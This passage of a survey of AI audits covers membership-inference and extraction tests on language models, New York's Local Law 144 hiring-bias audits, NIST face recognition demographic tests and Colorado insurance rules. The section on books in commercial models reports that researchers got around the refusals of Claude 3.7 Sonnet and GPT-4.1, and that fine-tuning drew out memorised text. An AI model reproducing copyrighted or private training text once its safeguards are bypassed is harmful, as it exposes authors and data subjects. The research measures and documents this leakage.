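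Existing attacks may also be far from the best possible. To judge whether a model's response to a record is unusual, an attacker needs reference data, meaning other records from the same population. Existing attacks use about as many reference records as the model had training records. In *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) studied a simple case in which the "model" is a noisy average of its training data. They proved that a successful attack can need far more, up to roughly the square of the number of training records, or about a million for a model trained on 1,000 records. Real models are more complicated, but the result suggests that an attacker with plenty of reference data could succeed where today's audits find nothing.

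### Why the trainer has to cooperate

This kind of audit requires the developer's help because the canaries have to be in the training data before training begins. The developer must insert the chosen canaries, leave the others out, and accept any loss of accuracy. For a white-box audit, the developer must also hand over a record of every training step. A regulator that wanted to check a promised ε this way would therefore have to be involved before training began.

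The auditor also has to trust the developer or supervise the training. A developer who knew which records were canaries could delete them, and the audit would find no leakage even if the model revealed a lot about real people. A filter like Modi and colleagues' could have a similar effect without anyone intending to cheat.

The coin flips make the comparison fair because the included and excluded canaries then differ systematically only in whether the model trained on them. An auditor who arrives after training cannot randomise inclusion, so they have to find non-members that resemble the training data closely enough for a difference in the model's behaviour to be evidence of membership.

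## Can a finished language model be tested for leaked training data?

Most auditors get access to a language model only after training is finished, when it is too late to insert canaries into the training data. The developer often keeps that data secret, and there is no second model, trained on the same data without the record in question, to use for comparison. An auditor can still try membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data, or extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the text.

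### Membership tests that worked without the model

To check a membership test, researchers need texts that were in the training data and texts that were not. When the data are secret, the easiest way to get both is to sort texts by date. The WikiMIA collection, for example, treats Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members, for use on models trained in between. The best published test found 43.2% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%.

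Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to sort the same texts without querying any model. One program classified a text as a member if it mentioned no date after 2022. This found 52.3% of the members at the same false positive rate. A classifier based only on which words each text contained found 94.7%. They did the same for seven other collections and beat the best published test every time.

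| Texts | False positive rate | Members found by the best published test | Members found without any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Scientific papers, all earlier dates against one later month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Image captions (LAION-MI) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Scientific papers, one month against the next | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

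Some of these collections came from researchers who had tried hard to remove such differences. The Gutenberg books all dated from 1850 to 1910, but the non-members had joined the website later, after it changed the ending of some links from ".htm" to ".html". The last row compares papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase linked to a conference deadline that month. (The margin in that row is too small to mean much, especially as Das and colleagues had to rebuild the collection themselves.)

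The published tests may still have detected some real traces of training. But this kind of evaluation cannot separate those traces from differences between the texts, so its success rates do not show how much a model leaks.

The solution is to draw members and non-members at random from the same source. A few developers have made this possible by splitting a large pool of text at random and training on only one part. Das and colleagues recommend the Pile, a public training collection with an official test set, and DataComp, a newer and much larger project. Auditors of commercial models rarely have such a split.

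### Results from fair comparisons

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) used the Pile's split to test the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. All five tests scored below 0.6 on most kinds of text. The exception was computer code, where scores reached about 0.7.

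The paper gives two main reasons. Developers train large models on enormous collections and usually show them each text about once, so each text leaves only a faint trace. The line between members and non-members is also blurred, because people quote and repeat one another. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also appeared in the training data, compared with 76.9% for computer code.

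All five tests used attacks that needed little compute, so a stronger attack might have done better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried LiRA, which compares a model with reference models trained with and without the record. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random halves of a collection of web pages, and used 128 reference models in each attack. The largest experiment drew on 100 million texts.

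With one pass through the data, as is usual for large models, AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. More computing power would probably not have changed this much, since doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved AUC by only 0.2%. Training a model on the same texts ten times had a larger effect, raising AUC from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. The one-pass figures therefore probably understate the risk for an organisation that adapts a model by training it several times on a small set of its own records.

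The attack's results for individual records were also unstable, often depending on chance features of the training run, such as the order of the training data. Among the 1,000 texts that LiRA flagged most strongly in one model, 713 were in the training data and 287 were not. That is much better than guessing, but it would be poor evidence about any one person's record.

The models were small by current standards, and Haghifam and colleagues' result leaves room for better attacks. Still, this is the strongest test of its kind among the studies here, and few auditors could afford to repeat it on a commercial model. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) offers developers a cheaper estimate. The method uses a model's losses on its training data and on held-out data to predict what share of members LiRA would find.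 Its typical error was 1.8 percentage points for five language models. An outside auditor cannot use the method without the training data.

### Why a membership test cannot prove that a text was used

Suppose a novelist wants to convince a judge that a company trained its model on her book. She needs to show that her test would rarely point to the book if the company had not used it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, write this false positive rate as

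FPR = P[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f is a model trained without x

Here x is the book, T is a score such as the model's loss on it, and S is the set of scores that the novelist counts as evidence that the model was trained on the book. To measure the rate, someone would have to train the model many times without the book and see how often the score fell in S. The novelist has only one finished model, does not know what its training data contained and could not afford to repeat the training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that she cannot establish an upper limit for the rate, however good her test is.

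They examine three ways around the problem. She could run the test on newer books that the company cannot have used, but these differ from hers in age and subject. Even if they matched hers in both, the test would only show how the model performs on other books, and hers might by chance be unusually easy to predict.

An author could instead compare texts published just before and just after the company stopped collecting training data. This reduces the difference in age between the two groups but helps only authors who published in those weeks. The company may also have last copied the relevant website a year earlier, in which case none of the texts would be in the training data.

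Finally, she could compare the published book with drafts that nobody else has seen. But the published version is probably more polished, and other texts refer to it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have picked Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because so many other people have written about Harry Potter.

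*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership tests often flag records that merely resemble a training record. A company accused of using someone's data could cite those errors in court.

Zhang and colleagues still consider membership inference sound when the auditor controls what goes into training, as in an audit of differential privacy, or when it only narrows a list of candidates that someone then checks by other means. They also accept three kinds of proof for a finished model.

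An author can hide a random string in a text before publishing it. A newspaper might add a random nine-digit number to each article and later compare the model's loss on the real number with its losses on the alternatives. If the model never saw the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to be near the top of the list. With N possible numbers, and a claim only when the real one is among the k with the lowest loss,

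FPR ≤ k / N

so a number in the lowest 1% gives a false positive rate of at most 1%. The newspaper can do this without the developer's help, but it has to act before the developer collects the article. An author can also add a watermark, a slight preference for words from a secret random list, and check whether the model has picked it up. The third kind of proof is extraction, the only one open to someone who took no precautions.

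### Measuring extraction

The usual test uses a passage of 100 tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a language model processes. The auditor gives the model the first 50 tokens and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50, or about 37 words. If the model always picks its most likely next token, the test gives a yes-or-no result.

This can miss passages that a model would often reproduce. Suppose a model gives 49 of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 99% each, but the remaining one only 40%, slightly less than some alternative. The yes-or-no test fails. Yet if the model chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chat services commonly do, it produces the whole passage about one time in four. Researchers therefore also calculate the probability of the passage, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

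q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₅₀

The chance that the passage appears at least once in n attempts is then

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.1% chance of reproducing a passage from its training data on each attempt, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing the passage at least once. Calculating the per-attempt chance exactly requires the model's token probabilities, which commercial services usually withhold.

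Requiring an exact match also excludes a passage that differs from the original by one comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) extends the calculation to continuations that nearly match the original.

### How long a match has to be

A capable model can complete a common phrase without having memorised any particular text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 control passages from entries dated after the training data ended.

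The model correctly continued 7.54% of the training passages for 10 tokens. It also correctly continued 1.84% of the control passages, so good guessing could account for about 24% of the apparent successes. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single control passage that turned out to contain text the model had seen, so it overstates the false positive rate.

The controls can also set the threshold for claiming that a passage was memorised. Suppose an auditor scores 999 control passages by the probability that the model produces them, and counts a suspect passage as memorised only if it scores higher than the tenth-highest control. If the suspect passage was not in the training data and is otherwise like the controls, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 passages, so the chance of a false claim is at most 1%.

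This method uses newer texts as controls, a workaround that Zhang and colleagues reject for membership inference. Cooper and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on how well the controls match the training passages. But a slight mismatch matters much less when the measured difference is large. The training passages yielded 50-token matches about 18 times as often as the controls, whereas the scores of members and non-members barely differed in Duan and colleagues' fair comparisons.

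Cooper and colleagues also applied the idea to whole books in Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. For each book, they took a newer one by the same author, removed its quotations from older works, and used its highest-scoring remaining passage as the threshold. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. The claim depends on a single control book, but 55.6% of the text still passed when the researchers made the threshold 100,000 times as strict.

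Most of that text would never appear in normal use. Only 12.3% of the book lay in passages that the model would very probably reproduce word for word within 100,000 attempts. At the study's highest threshold, a probability of 10⁻²¹, a passage would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if it is memorised and likely to appear within a realistic number of tries. An auditor would report the smaller figure to show what users might see and the larger to show what the model contains.

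### Books in commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial chat models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-verbatim passages with at least 100 matching words, in the same order as in the book, and divided the total by the book's length. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs gave:

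| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to extract the text, while the other two models produced it when asked directly. Even 4.0% of this book is about 3,000 words, which is far too much to reproduce by coincidence.

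The researchers used different settings for each model and reported the run that recovered the most, so the figures should not be read as a ranking. They are also not typical of books in general, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose titles that an open-weight model was known to have memorised. Even so, most of their experiments recovered 10% or less.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that commercial models can reproduce long passages of copyrighted books after fine-tuning (further training) on other books. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels brought out passages from Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, so those passages must have come from earlier training. In the study, one model reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

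Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes the 85–90% figure but accepts that the long passages, the longest of about 460 words, are genuine. The figure counts every match of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts at each part of the book. The prompts included detailed summaries of the passages sought, so a model could sometimes match the original by rearranging words from the summary. Cooper also worked on the two studies of books described above, which use rival measures.

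The study's figures support the objection. In 24 of its 243 results, it reports that a model had memorised 20–51% of a book even though the model produced no passage longer than 20 words. GPT-4o fine-tuned on synthetic stories scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although the study describes extraction in that condition as minimal. Cooper points out that the researchers never ran the same procedure on books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how much of the score was coincidence.

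### One passage and none

Reproducing a long, distinctive passage is strong evidence that a model was trained on it, because so many other continuations were possible. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if an auditor tries P prompts and there are U equally plausible answers, a model that was not trained on the text would produce it with a probability of at most about P/U. For ordinary prose, U grows rapidly with each extra word. A short string can also be enough if it is hard to guess. For a random ten-digit reference number and 1,000 prompts, P/U is one in ten million, provided that none of the prompts reveals the number.

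Recovering a passage from a model proves only that the model was trained on that passage. The model may have learned a famous paragraph from a review that quoted it, so recovering the paragraph does not prove that the developer used the whole book. Results for famous books are also weak evidence of how often models reveal personal records. Models are more likely to memorise repeated text, and popular books appear in many copies across the web, while a private record may appear only once.

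Failing to recover a text is much weaker evidence, because a model can learn from a text without memorising it. Llama's training data included the novel *Killer Instinct*, yet Cooper and colleagues found almost no sign of it in the model. A text can also leave a trace that extraction misses. Hayes and colleagues identified 713 training-set members, but none was practically extractable. Even the easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extraction.

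Safeguards can also hide memorised text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so its 4.0% result partly reflects its willingness to answer. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, models that had given only loose paraphrases before fine-tuning produced long verbatim passages afterwards. Testing only the original versions would have revealed very little of this text.

If n independent attempts to extract a passage all fail, an auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of success on each attempt is below about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, that limit is about 0.3%, so a service that received the same request a million times could still reproduce the passage up to about 3,000 times. The limit applies only to the prompt and settings that the auditor tried.

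## What has New York's compulsory bias audit shown?

Companies agreed to some of the audits described so far, and researchers did others without asking, but New York City requires one kind by law. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

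### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that screens people for a job or promotion in the city by giving them a score, ranking, classification or recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defines this phrase narrowly in a rule. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human reviewers.

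Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and an applicant has no way of knowing which duties apply. An employer that gives the software's score half the weight in its decisions and splits the rest between experience and a written test needs an audit, but one that gives all three equal weight does not.

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial stake in either. The employer must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer need not offer one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

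### The two calculations

If a tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio in the way that the four-fifths rule does. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate:

scoring rate = members of the group who score above the median of all applicants / all members of the group

The impact ratio is then the group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. The auditor makes these comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law requires no test for age or disability. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must justify the omission and give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate.

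Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for the audit. In one of the city's own examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women score above the median, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking the law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The example has only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median, and the rule does not require a test of statistical significance.

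The law requires only a ratio of the rates at which groups score above the median, but employers seldom use the median as their cutoff, as *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and their scores form bell curves of the same width, with the women's average lower by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of the men and 46% of the women score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, 11.7% of the men and 8.3% of the women get interviews, a ratio of about 0.7.

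### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, and some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and position separately. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. The researchers found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

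In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

The 53% is weaker evidence of discrimination than it looks, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. If an audit had 25 independent ratios, each with a 3% chance of falling below 0.8, there would be a 53% chance that at least one did. Some of the groups are also very small.

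Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. The city's rule lets auditors combine records from several employers and several kinds of job, even though Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling hid disparities at individual positions. An employer may rely on the combined result if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, shared some figures and probably drew on the same analyses.

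Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores give every group about the same chance whatever the tool does, so this audit could not have detected bias. In another case, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the type of data in the remaining 9%.

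Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because it divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Most of these audits came from DCI Consulting Group, whose method of combining results sometimes used a different group as the baseline.

Some companies nevertheless presented their audits as proof of fairness. One dashboard marked every result green using only test data. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed", even though for some of them it didn't know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

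### How much the missing data could matter

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants, and in several it was unknown for most. The required calculations leave these applicants out, and Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could change each published ratio.

Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x other applicants did not state their group. If all x belong to this group, its selection rate is lowest when the tool rejected all of them and highest when it selected all of them:

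s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio. In another of the city's examples, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, and the published ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The sex or race of another 250 applicants is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants would be between 170/640 and 420/640, and the ratio would be between 0.51 and 1.27.

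Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios the researchers examined could have been below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. In the city's example, about 38 of the 250 would then be Black, and the ratio would be between 0.77 and 0.94.

The two assumptions give such different answers because of small groups. If the other groups' rates stay fixed and N is the number of applicants whose group is known, the lowest possible ratios are

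all missing applicants in one group: published ratio × n / (n + x)

same make-up as known applicants: published ratio × N / (N + x)

A group of 40 people in a dataset of 2,000 might have a published ratio of 1.0. Under the first assumption, its actual ratio could be below 0.8 if only 11 applicants were missing. Under the second, more than 500 would have to be missing.

Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools violate the four-fifths rule. Each lower limit assumes that the missing applicants all come from one group, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is unlikely, and that the tool rejected every one of them. They also considered it unlikely that the missing applicants have the same make-up as the rest, since people who withhold their race may differ from those who state it. Both percentages also count any published ratio that was already below 0.8.

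Auditors could often narrow these ranges, because the tool also assessed the missing applicants. If it selected 115 of the 250 people in the city's example, it rejected the other 135. The range would then shrink to between 0.63 and 1.09, with the white selection rate held fixed. The published summary must state how many applicants are missing, but not the tool's results for them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report both.

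### Employers that published nothing

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested how easily a job seeker could find the audits. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published a report.

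These numbers do not establish that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no report might not use such software, or might use it in a way that the law does not cover. It might also have kept its audit private or posted it where the students did not look. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others were obliged to, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The sample consisted largely of employers that recruit Cornell students. The students who searched for reports did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants.

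Some evidence suggests that employers publish mainly favourable results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. This is compatible with Gerchick and colleagues' 53%, which counts audits rather than ratios and comes from a later, larger sample. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

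An employer could have a financial reason not to publish its audit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. They consider their evidence consistent with selective publication but not proof of it.

Some employers avoided the choice by giving up the software. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* quotes an employment lawyer who had heard of this from several people. Some of the lawyer's clients worried that they would go back to recruiting through alumni networks and word of mouth, which could make their applicant pool less diverse. Nobody has measured whether that happened.

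### Two years of enforcement

The department mostly waited for complaints and received few. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers complied, because rejected applicants seldom know that software made the decision, let alone whether the law covers it.

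In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review that judged the enforcement system ineffective between July 2023 and June 2025. The city department enforcing the law had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state's auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17.

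*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI, which sells these audits, reports that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. One company can have several problems, so the 17 potential violations may involve fewer than 17 companies. The department took the 32 companies from lists of employers known to have published audits, so neither count covers employers that published nothing.

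The state's auditors also called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it had done little to look for it. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and check published audits more closely. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding other breaches, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the state had identified.

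### What changed in 2026

The department has a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It has also gained a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. The council has also ordered, in *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), a study of how such tools affect employees.

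These steps could make enforcement more effective, but they do not change the required calculations or add a pass mark. As late as August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) said that enforcement could tighten if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations.

### A first disclosure law and its loopholes

The strongest argument for the law is that it made employers publish figures that outsiders could check. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* described it as one of the first laws in the world to require an independent audit of algorithmic systems for bias. Much of the evidence against the audits comes from these disclosures. The rule requires employers that rely on test data to explain how the data were generated. It also requires employers to state how many applicants are missing from the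 calculations. The department added this second duty after public consultation, and it made Gerchick and colleagues' ranges possible. Other lawmakers have borrowed from the law, but not always its audit requirement. Cunningham and Witt note that a Connecticut law due to take effect in October 2027 draws on New York's but requires notices instead of bias audits.

Critics object that employers and auditors have too much freedom to choose favourable data. An employer with enough records may use only its own or combine them with other employers' records, and the rule does not specify what period the data must cover. Some of the 2024 audits appeared to reuse data from the same period as the previous year's audits, while others used newer records or a mixture of old and new.

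This freedom can matter a lot when a tool's ratio is close to the 0.8 threshold. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 50% for one group and 39% for another, a ratio of 0.78, and 200 people from each group apply every quarter. In any one quarter, the observed ratio has about a 41% chance of being at least 0.8. An employer that could choose the best of four quarters would have about an 88% chance of getting such a ratio. The published summary would not show that the employer had looked at the other three.

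A pass mark on its own would give employers more reason to search for a favourable sample. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register a compliant audit with the city before they use a tool, and keep old reports online. They also want auditors to explain how the data were collected from employers and then combined or filtered, and to report disparities across the whole range of scores as well as at the median. With a register, using a covered tool without a registered audit would be a clear breach, but the city would still have to check employers' own judgements about which tools the law covers.

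## Which other discrimination tests have been standardised?

A standard for discrimination testing may specify the procedure (which data to collect and how to run the test), the metric or the pass mark, or it may only state what auditors must be able to do. New York's law specifies a metric but no pass mark, as do most other standards that include a metric.

### Face recognition

Face recognition has the most complete standards, partly because testers know the right answers: two photographs either show the same person or they don't. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests algorithms that developers submit to it. Each algorithm gives a pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* covers two error rates:

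false match rate = pairs of different people declared a match / all pairs of different people

false non-match rate = pairs of the same person not declared a match / all pairs of the same person

To measure false matches, NIST compares high-quality portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 groups. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 0.00003, or about one in 33,000 pairs, and then calculates the rate for each group. This prevents developers from improving their results by choosing a favourable threshold. For false non-matches, NIST compares portraits with medium-quality photographs from airport immigration checks, and it breaks the results down by region of birth only. Region of birth is a rough substitute for race, since Black and white people born in the United States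 have the same region of birth.

Poor photography can cause false non-matches in particular groups, such as when a camera under-exposes dark skin or nobody adjusts it for very short people. Better cameras won't remove most of the differences in false match rates between groups, because these occur even when the photographs are excellent. One possible cause is that the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups.

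When false matches are this rare, a small audit is unlikely to detect even a large disparity between groups. Suppose the false match rate is 0.00003 for one group and ten times as high for another, and an auditor tests 10,000 independent pairs from each. The expected number of false matches is 0.3 in the first group and three in the second. Even if the first group has none, the second needs at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, so an audit of this size would miss the disparity more than nine times in ten.

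NIST fixes the procedure but publishes several competing summaries of the results, including the ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's and the ratio of the worst group's rate to the average. These can rank algorithms differently. In this invented example, the group columns show false matches per 100,000 pairs:

| Algorithm | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Worst ÷ best | Worst ÷ average |
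|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Algorithm A looks worse on the first ratio because one group does unusually well, and B looks worse on the second because one group does unusually badly. NIST does not set a limit for either ratio.

In its first demographic report, published in 2019, NIST found that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently for different groups. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, by the Security Industry Association, a trade body, cites one NIST example in which the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men, 10 and 2.5 times the rate for white men. The association stresses that all the rates were low and that many of the algorithms submitted were at an early stage of development. Those figures are now old. Grother's slides for NIST, with data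 up to 2026, show lasting gains in accuracy by one developer, Rank One Computing. Grother also warns that organisations may keep using old algorithms. NIST last updated its demographic tables in March 2025.

A low false match rate can still produce many errors when police or shops search a large collection of photographs. If the software compares the person separately with 1,000 photographs of people of the same sex, age group and region, a false match rate of 0.00003 gives a 3% chance of at least one false match. A rate of 0.0003 gives 26%. NIST cautions that some search software works differently and needs its own tests.

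NIST tests face recognition algorithms, but the organisations that use them add their own cameras, thresholds and staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors by March 2026. In one case, police held a woman for 11 hours while she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. Federal regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, noting that the technology had produced more false positives in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

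An international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, applies to biometric systems generally. According to ISO (2024), it sets requirements for estimating and reporting how performance differs between demographic groups, including differences in error rates, similarity scores and how often a system fails to enrol someone. A tester needs to know the demographics of the population of interest but doesn't need detailed knowledge of the algorithm, so the standard can suit an auditor with black-box access. Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved* reported that the standard also defines an "aggregate equitability measure". ISO's summary of the standard mentions no maximum acceptable difference. The standard came out in October 2024, and work on a revision began in January 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*, a project record from DIN, Germany's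 standards body.

### Insurance in Colorado

Colorado has come closest to setting a threshold for action. A 2021 statute, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data*, bars insurers from unfair discrimination based on race, religion, sex, disability and several other traits. It also restricts their use of outside data, such as credit scores and shopping habits, and of algorithms that rely on it.

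The Colorado Division of Insurance has so far completed only its rules on governance and has not yet adopted the required discrimination tests. Its *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) applies to life, car and health insurers and covers only race. Insurers must keep an inventory of their outside data and models, put the board or one of its committees in charge of oversight, and correct any unfair discrimination they find through the Division's tests. They remain responsible when a vendor supplies the model.

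It did publish a draft in September 2023, for life insurance only. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, an insurer would estimate each applicant's race from first name, surname and address, using a version of the imputation method that US auditors commonly use. It would then compare Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with white ones, in these steps:

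1. Fit a logistic regression, a model of the probability of approval, with race as an input. The insurer may also adjust for age, gender, tobacco use, policy type and the amount insured.
2. Stop if the difference in approval rates is not significant at the 5% level, or if it is below five percentage points.
3. Otherwise, look for the cause by fitting the model twice with all the insurer's variables, once with race and once without. If the coefficient (weight) of any outside data variable changes, treat that variable as unfairly discriminatory and fix the problem.

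A similar test would apply to premiums. If a group's premium per $1,000 of cover was significantly different from that of white customers and at least 5% above the average for all policies, the insurer would have to investigate.

The five-point threshold is stricter than the four-fifths rule whenever the most approved group's rate is above 25%. For example, approval rates of 90% and 84% have a ratio of 0.93, which passes the four-fifths rule, but Colorado would require investigation of the six-point gap if it was statistically significant. A small insurer could often avoid further investigation even with a larger gap, because the gap might not be significant with so few applicants.

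The third step is much too strict if insurers take it literally. In the premium model, with one race variable,

b₁ − b₂ = c × d

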